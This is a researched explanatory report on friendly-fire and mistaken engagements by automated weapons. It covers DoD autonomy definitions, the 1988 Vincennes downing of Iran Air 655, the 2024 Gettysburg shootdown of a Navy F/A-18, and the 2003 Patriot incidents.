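# Mistaken Engagements by Automated and Autonomous Weapons: A Comparison of Systems, Incidents and Causes

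## What counts as a mistaken engagement, and how autonomous are the weapons?

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes mistook the airliner Iran Air flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In military usage, an engagement is an attack on a particular target. This was a mistaken engagement, which means a use of a weapon that hits, or flies at, people or objects its operators did not mean to attack. When the victims belong to the shooter's own or allied forces, it is usually called friendly fire.

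Soldiers have made such mistakes with every kind of weapon. Since the Second World War, though, machines have taken over more and more of the work between noticing an object and hitting it. Radars and computers find aircraft, label them and recommend which ones to shoot at. Missiles and torpedoes steer themselves, and some guns and drones pick a target and attack it without anyone approving the shot. Weapons of all these kinds have killed the wrong people, and the machine's share of the error has varied a good deal.

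### The official definitions

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The usual starting point is therefore the US military's policy, Directive 3000.09. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It was still the latest version on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

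The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force used against "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" as targets of US operations. The definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning harm to bystanders and property beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when forces may shoot) allow. "Mistaken engagement" means nearly the same thing, but applies to weapons of any country.

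The definition depends on what people intended, so a weapon can work exactly to specification and still produce a mistaken engagement. The crew of the Vincennes intended to hit the object on their radar but did not intend to hit an airliner, so a pedantic reading of the definition might exclude Iran Air 655, the best-known case. A more sensible test is whether the operators would have attacked if they had known what the object was. That test includes Iran Air 655 and excludes deliberate attacks on civilians, however automated the weapon.

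The directive uses a separate term, failure, for a system that does not perform as its designers or users intended. The possible causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A failure may or may not lead to an unintended engagement. When explaining particular incidents, it also helps to separate the trigger from contributing causes. The trigger is the event that led directly to firing, such as a friendly jet not answering a radio query. Contributing causes, such as a crew's inadequate training, made the error possible or kept anyone from catching it.

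The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign group critical of the policy, noted that the new edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

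The directive also uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapons" for weapons that fire on their own while a person watches and can step in. The Congressional Research Service describes the human as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. These popular phrases don't quite match the official categories, because the directive treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones. A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon in official American usage, even if a sailor sits beside it ready to switch it off.

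The same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how specifically a person selects its targets. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to qualify. A missile that somebody sends at one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the missile itself determines which tank to hit. If its orders are to find any tank of that model, it is autonomous. Homing missiles that need no help after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. The missile cannot enforce this condition, so if the crew's procedure fails, a weapon classed as semi-autonomous can attack something that nobody selected.

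These borders help explain why the meaning of "autonomous weapons" remains in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes this lack of agreement as a critical gap. The policy's central requirement is also loose. Weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that, as the Arms Control Association notes, has lacked a clear definition. A person does not have to approve each shot, but the Congressional Research Service interprets the requirement as calling for human involvement in the broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

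### From detection to impact

Definitions that classify weapons don't show when in an attack an accident happens. A typical air defence system attacks in six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and guide.

Some weapons detect targets with radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. Others use a heat sensor, a camera or a receiver tuned to enemy radars. Detection is almost always automatic. Software filters out echoes from waves, rain and birds before an operator looks at the screen, but it can also remove a real aircraft or let through a false echo.

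Next, software links the echoes over time and opens a track, which is a running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. Ships, aircraft and ground batteries exchange tracks over data links. The result is the air picture, a shared display of every known object in the air, built from several radars and links. The display consists of estimates, so it can differ from what is actually in the sky. Two radars that disagree slightly about a position can produce two tracks for one aircraft, and a broken link can leave an old track on the screen after the aircraft has moved on. Operators can correct these errors if they notice them, but most of the time the machines build the picture without human help.

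Identification is the hardest step. The standard tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. Military aircraft use encrypted codes, while airliners answer in an open civilian format. Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile than a correct military answer is that it is friendly, because a friendly aircraft also stays silent if its equipment is broken, switched off or holding an out-of-date code.

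Failure to answer IFF is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when most of the aircraft nearby are friendly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy pass a battery, and that 99% of the friendly aircraft answer correctly. Eleven aircraft stay silent, and ten of them are friendly. A crew that shot at every silent aircraft would be wrong ten times out of eleven. If 1,000 enemies and ten friendly aircraft passed instead, the same crew would almost always be right. A rule that worked well in one war, or in an exercise full of simulated attackers, can therefore be dangerous in the next war even if IFF performs identically.

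Crews therefore also consider the aircraft's speed, height, course and radar emissions, whether it follows a civilian air route, and whether the pilot answers warnings. Software can combine some of this evidence under rules that people wrote beforehand and, without anyone's approval, give the track a label such as "hostile", on which all later steps depend.

Next, a person or a computer chooses the track as a target, a step the directive calls target selection. A computer may rank the threats and recommend a shot, and in some settings it may also make the decision.

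To fire, the launcher or gun needs a valid command and must point within its permitted arc, the sector in which it can shoot without endangering its own side. A computer commonly calculates when to fire. Faults at this step are more often mechanical or electrical than errors of judgement, and they can make a weapon fire without an order.

Guidance steers a missile from launch to impact. Some missiles depend on a radar at the launcher until impact, which gives the crew at least a chance to break off the attack. Others home by themselves on heat, on echoes from their own small radar or, for anti-radiation missiles, on the signals another radar emits. Such a missile steers toward whatever in its field of view best matches its settings, and the crew often cannot stop it after launch.

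A loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that searches an area and then dives on a target, changes the order because launch comes before detection, identification and the decision to attack. In some models, no operator is involved in those later steps. Whoever launches one of these models chooses an area and a kind of target, but does not know which object it will hit.

The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot and guide the missile to the target. The operator has to keep control only of target selection. But an operator who relies on the machine's labels to select a target may have little independent way to tell when a label is wrong.

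### Manual and supervised mode

Many air defence systems have more than one operating mode. In manual mode, a person must approve each firing, whatever the computer recommends. In supervised mode, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it in time.

The argument for supervised mode is speed. A close-in weapon is a short-range automatic gun or missile that defends a ship or base in the last seconds of an attack. An anti-ship missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so from 1.5 kilometres away it arrives in five seconds. That leaves an operator very little time to look at a screen, judge and press a button. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service, but it exempts supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed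 attacks, provided their targets are objects and not people.

The two modes can be similar in practice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and it may lead a crew to approve every track that the computer classifies as hostile. Manual mode then protects a misidentified aircraft little better than supervised mode. People also make decisions in supervised mode, since somebody switches it on, chooses the sector it covers and accepts the rules by which it picks targets.

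In most of the documented cases, a person made the final decision to fire, as the captain of the Vincennes did. Few of the incidents were failures of a fully autonomous weapon, one that chose and attacked its target with nobody in a position to intervene. The incidents are therefore mainly evidence about people who acted on automated information, and far fewer of them offer lessons about weapons that need no human approval.

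### Five kinds of incident

The mistakes themselves fall into five kinds:

- A friend taken for an enemy. The system or its crew labels an allied aircraft, vehicle or ship as hostile and attacks it.
- A civilian taken for a military target. Airliners are the deadliest example, since one missile can kill several hundred people.
- A weapon that homes on the wrong object after launch. The crew may have chosen a proper target, but the weapon's own sensor settles on something else.
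- Firing without a valid command or outside the intended arc. A gun goes off when no one has ordered it to, or it keeps shooting while it swings past the limits of its sector.
- An attack that misses its intended target and harms others. An example would be a defensive missile that fails to hit a drone and comes down on a block of flats.

These categories describe what happened but don't identify the cause. A friend can be mistaken for an enemy because of a dead transponder (the radio that answers IFF queries), a confused air picture or a crew that expected an attack. The categories can also overlap. A loitering munition diving on a civilian lorry counts as both mistaking a civilian for a military target and attacking the wrong object after launch. In such cases it is usually more informative to ask whether a person had the chance to judge that particular object before the weapon committed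 to it.

### Which cases count

This comparison includes cases in which a machine identified, recommended or selected the target, or fired, and the operators did not intend the result. The rule is deliberately broad, because requiring the machine to have selected the target itself would exclude the Vincennes and most of the other well-documented disasters, and with them most of the evidence on how a computer's wrong identification leads to an attack. But the broad rule covers both a computer that displayed a misleading label and a gun that fired by itself, so a raw count of incidents would give these different cases equal weight.

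The rule still excludes purely human errors, such as when a pilot mistakes a friendly convoy by eye and drops an unguided bomb on it. It also excludes ordinary mines, although they go off without anyone's approval. The directive does not cover them either, and they have so many victims that including them would obscure the other cases. Near misses, in which someone stopped the attack before anything left the launcher, do not meet the definition of an engagement. They would be very useful to study, but few become public. The Arms Control Association reports that a draft defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026, would set up a repository for near misses, system failures and unintended behaviour.

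A failure to fire is a different error from a mistaken engagement, because nobody attacks the wrong target. But a real missile that gets through can kill just as many people, and every safeguard against one error risks more of the other.

This report does not count strikes that staff merely planned with AI software. Such software does recommend targets, but it does so before the engagement begins, often as one source among several, and the weapon then flies to a place that people gave it. If a strike hits the wrong people, outsiders can rarely establish whether the error came from the software, an analyst or an old database, so they usually cannot tell whether the machine's part in the attack went wrong.

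## Why did Aegis cruisers fire on an airliner in 1988 and on US Navy jets in 2024?

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a ship's main radar, the SPY-1, to computers that track what the radar detects and to missile launchers. It can track several hundred objects almost at once, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a thesis on the Vincennes disaster. It also shares its tracks with other ships and aircraft.

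The crew runs Aegis from a room called the combat information center. In 1988 the captain and senior officers sat there in front of large screens that showed each track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. The screens could not show live altitude, so an operator had to select an aircraft's track at a console and read its altitude from a small panel of text.

Aegis left identification, the hardest step, mostly to people. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Operators supplied labels such as "F-14", and the system displayed them.

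Firing also took several human actions. On the Vincennes, a missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order before pressing a button marked "firing authorize", and the captain turned a key. The missiles were effectively in manual mode. One of the ship's close-in guns was set to automatic, but with "hold fire" switched on. The Pentagon removed the ship's pre-set combat rules from the public version of the report, so that version doesn't show how much Aegis could have done without human action.

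### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Published accounts of the Vincennes case use three different time zones. The official report uses Zulu time, the military name for Greenwich Mean Time, and puts Iran Air 655's take-off at 06:47. Other naval accounts use a time zone three hours ahead and put it at 09:47. In Iran it was 10:17. The times below are in Iranian time.

The airliner took off while two US warships were fighting Iranian gunboats. The gunboats had been threatening merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and at about 9:45 one of them fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery headed for the boats at high speed. At 10:11 headquarters in Bahrain gave Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes permission to shoot, and at 10:13 both ships opened fire.

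The official investigators described the boats as closing on the American ships, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. Later evidence is less favourable to Rogers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the helicopter's pilot admitted under oath that he had flown closer to the boats than the rules allowed. The public report left out that the ships had entered Iranian territorial waters at about 10:10. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats turned towards the Vincennes at the equivalent of 10:12, a minute after Rogers got permission to fire. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, agrees in *The Fog of War* that the ships were in Iranian waters, against standing orders. Rogers seems to have had considerable choice about entering the fight that then took up most of his attention.

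The ship's tapes recorded the airliner's distance and altitude throughout the flight. The table shows those figures alongside the crew's actions. Distances are in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

| Iranian time | Distance | Altitude in feet | In the combat information center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
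| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a possible F-14; a gun jams |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
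| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude follow within the minute |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time the ship was still fighting the boats. When the forward gun jammed, the crew put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center.

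Cox reports that the sailor who checked the timetable found no matching flight. The check was difficult because the flight was 27 minutes late, the room was dark, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

#### How an airliner became an F-14

Bandar Abbas airport served both airliners and military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Aircraft reply to IFF signals in several modes, including Mode II, which is military, and Mode III, the civilian mode, which any aircraft may use. The airliner sent Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight, and Aegis recorded no other IFF reply from it. At 10:20, however, the identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

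U.S. Department of Defense investigators thought this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor was using a separate IFF panel that picked up replies from a set distance. When the supervisor selected the airliner just after take-off, the panel was set to the distance of the airport. An operator had to change this setting by hand, and it stayed there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface, an effect called ducting, so a reply from the runway could reach the ship.

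From then on, most of the room treated the aircraft as an F-14. Someone put that label on the large screen, and the ship repeated it to headquarters, which had no usable live data link to check it against. One officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

Crowe argued that the F-14 label had made little difference. Without it, the track would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label was about as dangerous as the false one. The crews' recent experience also encouraged them to assume the worst. In the month before the disaster, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. More than 1,000 commercial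 flights a week crossed the area, so the challenged aircraft were a very unrepresentative sample of the traffic. This experience could lead crews to expect that any aircraft they needed to challenge was military.

The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings also made it seem hostile. Cox counts ten warnings, seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, and none on air traffic control frequencies. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and two control centres to monitor the international distress frequency. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known whom the ship was addressing. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one message was unmistakably meant for this aircraft. Another ship, the frigate Sides, sent it 40 seconds before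 the launch.

#### The false report of a descent

The airliner climbed from take-off until the missile hit it, but Rogers heard that it was descending. According to Crowe, the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. In the next 20 to 30 seconds, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer calling out data on the track, reported that its altitude was decreasing. The text panel at the coordinator's console would have shown it increasing. The air-warfare officer next to Rogers passed the report on without checking a similar panel directly in front of the officer's seat.

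Senior commanders disagreed about how much the report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

The investigators offered two possible explanations for the error. Stress and the expectation of an attack may have distorted what the coordinator perceived. Or the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was decreasing, and listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitudes. Several witnesses remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes record that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. Some witnesses who described a descent may therefore have been remembering the crash.

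Rogers later gave another explanation, which Dotterway wrote up with his help. Ships on a data link number their new tracks from assigned blocks, so that everyone can refer to an aircraft by the same number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, and the Sides entered it as 4131. Aegis automatically matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. Nothing on the consoles alerted the crew to the change.

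By coincidence, the destroyer Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, then assigned track number 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet. The British destroyer HMS Manchester relayed that track to the network the Vincennes was using. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, which called up data on the A-6. That jet was descending from about 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

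The investigators had concluded that no track "crossover" occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding is compatible with Rogers's explanation, which depends on the reuse of 4474. The investigators' own timeline supports part of his explanation. At 10:22 a fire-control operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the tapes show that it was an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner never went faster than 385.

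Cox goes a little too far in presenting the story of the reused number as fact. The tapes did not capture Rogers's question or the answer, and the explanation comes from the officer with the most to gain from it. Track 4474 also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest, and the coordinator's repeated reports of falling altitude came after that. The mix-up probably happened and may well have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, but it can't explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent while tracking the right aircraft.

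#### What the Sides saw

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and received much the same data over the link. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it was climbing, was slow for a fighter and gave off no radar signals, and because he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship.

Carlson had also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, and it flew on. Iranian military aircraft usually turned for home when American ships did this, but airliners don't normally carry equipment that can detect it, so the response fits an airliner better than a fighter. The Vincennes ran the same test at 20 miles, and someone aboard thought the aircraft veered towards the Elmer Montgomery in response.

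Some of the Sides's crew read the civilian code and took the aircraft for a flight carrying pilgrims. They say they reported this to an officer, who did not remember hearing it. Cox writes that Carlson identified an airliner, but by Carlson's own account in the U.S. Naval Institute study, he judged the aircraft only a "non-threat" and learned that it was a commercial flight after the Vincennes had fired. Carlson was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he intended to shoot, but assumed that an Aegis cruiser had better information: "He must know something I don't know."

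The two captains' situations differed somewhat. The airliner was going to pass the Sides at a distance but fly almost directly over the Vincennes, and the Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not in a gunfight. Carlson also looked at the aircraft's altitude himself, while Rogers relied on what others said about it. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a crew could judge the aircraft harmless from the data available.

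The investigators concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Captain Rogers might not have fired if Aegis data had been his only source of information. The tapes show that the system had the correct altitude and civilian code throughout. But its design made mistakes easier. The IFF panel could stay fixed on an airport while the selected aircraft flew away, the large screens omitted altitude, and track numbers changed without warning. The investigators recommended work on the first two problems. Their conclusion rules out a malfunction, but it is much weaker evidence that the system was well designed for its users. They also found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and recommended no discipline for anyone.

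### The Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for a strike group made up of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. They were in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. The Navy released its investigation of the 2024 incident on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

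The Gettysburg's crew hardly knew the group they were protecting. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that investigators found the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December, and its crew took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Yemen three days later. Its watch team did not understand when the strike would take place or how the jets were supposed to return.

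Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest account of that night. It uses Zulu time, which is three hours behind Yemen, so the shootdown fell on 21 December in the ships' log and on 22 December locally. The jets took off at around 5 p.m. Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

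The strike group faced a real threat and shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. As the last American jets came back, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A new watch was taking over. The crew had to reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage so that the cruiser's helicopter could land, and coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the ship fired. The radar on the group's E-2D early-warning aircraft was faulty.

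Two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the ship's crew took them for cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the ship fired an SM-2 missile at each jet. The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members watched the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

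The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile heading for them. The pilot lit the afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed about 100 feet behind the jet and exploded in the water. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer had noticed that a supposed missile was showing as friendly. But the battle watch captain, the officer who could have stopped the attack, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had flown long before then, so an order at that point would have protected only the remaining aircraft.

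#### Why the jets were "unknown"

Failures in two systems made it hard for the Gettysburg to recognise friendly aircraft. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, with numerous outages in the last days and hours before the shootdown. At times, the IFF equipment displayed old replies, did not show replies in the current military format, or failed to match its information with that from the ship's other sensor network.

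The watch team on duty did not know that IFF was not working, because earlier crews had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command. This probably mattered as much as the faults, because a crew that believes its IFF works will treat a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Intermittent faults are particularly bad because each period of normal operation gives the crew a reason to trust the next missing reply.

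Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentator's blog post, adds that one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions. Apparently the operator pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer system. The published quotations from the investigation don't confirm the story, so it is best treated as a lead to follow up.

#### A captain's fault or the fleet's?

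The investigators put much of the responsibility on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's quotation. They added that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which roughly means speaking up firmly when something looks wrong.

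A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board", according to TWZ. The Navy has since paid for software repairs. The official's account, the repairs and the investigators' reference to the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 are hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's remark that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown.

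Software faults were widespread in the fleet, but the investigators still found against the captain because they held that the captain could have understood the faults and reduced the danger from them. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so the faults alone did not make a shootdown inevitable. But the Navy was relying on each crew to compensate for equipment that often gave misleading information. Air Force Times reports that Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess the strike group's accumulated risk.

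### Comparing the two cruisers

The two cases have several things in common:

- Both crews had been in action within the previous few hours and had good reason to expect an attack from the air.
- Neither crew had positive proof that its target was hostile. The aircraft started out as unknown, and the crew filled the gap with the threat it expected.
- People elsewhere judged the situation better. Carlson accepted the F-14 label but thought the aircraft no threat, and the F/A-18 crews knew perfectly well who they were, but none of this stopped the launches.
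- A captain decided to fire, and the missiles then worked as intended, apart from the one that narrowly missed.

The main difference is that Aegis had correct identification data in 1988, but in 2024 some of it was missing or wrong before people made any mistakes. In 1988 the system held the airliner's correct altitude and civilian code, and people misread them or reported something different. Showing the captain the computer's figures more clearly might have saved Iran Air 655, but it would have helped the F/A-18s much less because the computer was displaying them as unknown.

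The Navy cleared Rogers even though his ship had accurate data, and blamed the Gettysburg's captain despite his ship's faulty equipment. This is partly because the investigators used different standards. In 1988 they judged Rogers by what his crew had reported, and in 2025 they judged the Gettysburg's captain by the "totality of information available". Rogers would have been much harder to clear by the second standard.

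The evidence supports little more than the investigators' "might not have engaged", so it is uncertain whether a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner. Accurate data would still have shown an unidentified aircraft that had left a partly military airfield, was flying towards the ship and was ignoring its warnings. A computer's decision would have depended on how much weight its rules gave to a steady climb and a civilian code, which an attacker could imitate.

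## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two allied jets in 2003?

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at radar screens. The battery normally exchanges radar tracks with a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews were not supposed to shoot at aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation (radar-homing) missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel that reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. "Why were the Patriots even shooting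 at aircraft?" asked Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, in the same article. In both shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at an incoming missile because their screens showed one.

### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's computer classifies tracks largely by how they move. A ballistic missile is fast and spends most of its flight on a predictable arc, so the computer can calculate where it came from and where it will land. An anti-radiation missile descends as it flies towards the radar. Aircraft are usually slower and often fly level or turn.

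The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of a British board of inquiry, reports that in 2003 Patriot's computer classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if it flew like one and showed other signs, such as not answering an IFF query. Programmers had set very broad criteria to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world.

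The exact thresholds are not public, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose one type of missile dives steeply at 1,000 metres a second and another approaches at a shallow angle at 250 metres a second. A rule that only sets limits on speed and angle must accept everything between these extremes to catch both. A jet descending at 250 metres a second towards a runway near the battery then also fits the rule. Only its IFF reply distinguishes it from a missile, so if its transponder has failed, the computer labels the jet a missile even though every part of the Patriot is working properly. Narrower limits, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would exclude more jets, but the battery might then fail to recognise a type that nobody knew Iraq had bought.

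*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes. Semi-automatic mode is manual, while automatic mode is supervised. Crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles because the engagement is too fast and complex for people to control each step.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48 local time on 23 March (23:48 GMT on 22 March), a Patriot missile hit the second jet at 17,938 feet, killing its pilot and navigator.

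*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy's 2013 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the jet's descent as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway. As the Tornado started down, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.

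The battery sent an IFF query in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, and got no reply. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not log a fault. McCarthy suspects this unit either failed to query the jet or had a fault of its own.

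Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board considered this a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made no difference, though, because a power failure that disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set would also have disabled Mode 1.

The crew had almost no other way to check because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they received no shared air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer fired the missile. Scharre, who had earlier helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, confirms in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the battery needed human approval for each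 engagement.

The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them, and on the third day of the war they could not be sure that Iraq had no such missiles left.

### The F-16, 24 March

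The radar of another Patriot battery, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the aircraft's crew thought the battery was an enemy's, so the pilot made the mistaken engagement, although the battery may have come close to making one too. Of the reports, only the Los Angeles Times says the battery was preparing to fire.

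None of these accounts gives the computer's classification of the F-16, the state of the aircraft's IFF, the battery's data links or the time the pilot had. The battery's operating mode is also uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody could have stopped a launch, and this would be the closest Patriot came in 2003 to operating as a fully autonomous weapon. But StrategyPage names no source, and an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) gave a simpler reason for the lack of casualties, that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

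By then aircrews had reason to fear Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account of pilots who manoeuvred hard and made "frantic calls" to radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. A false alarm by the battery could therefore lead a pilot to make a second mistake, which could have killed the Patriot's crew.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to "ready". According to Hawley, commanders wanted a chance to look again before firing.

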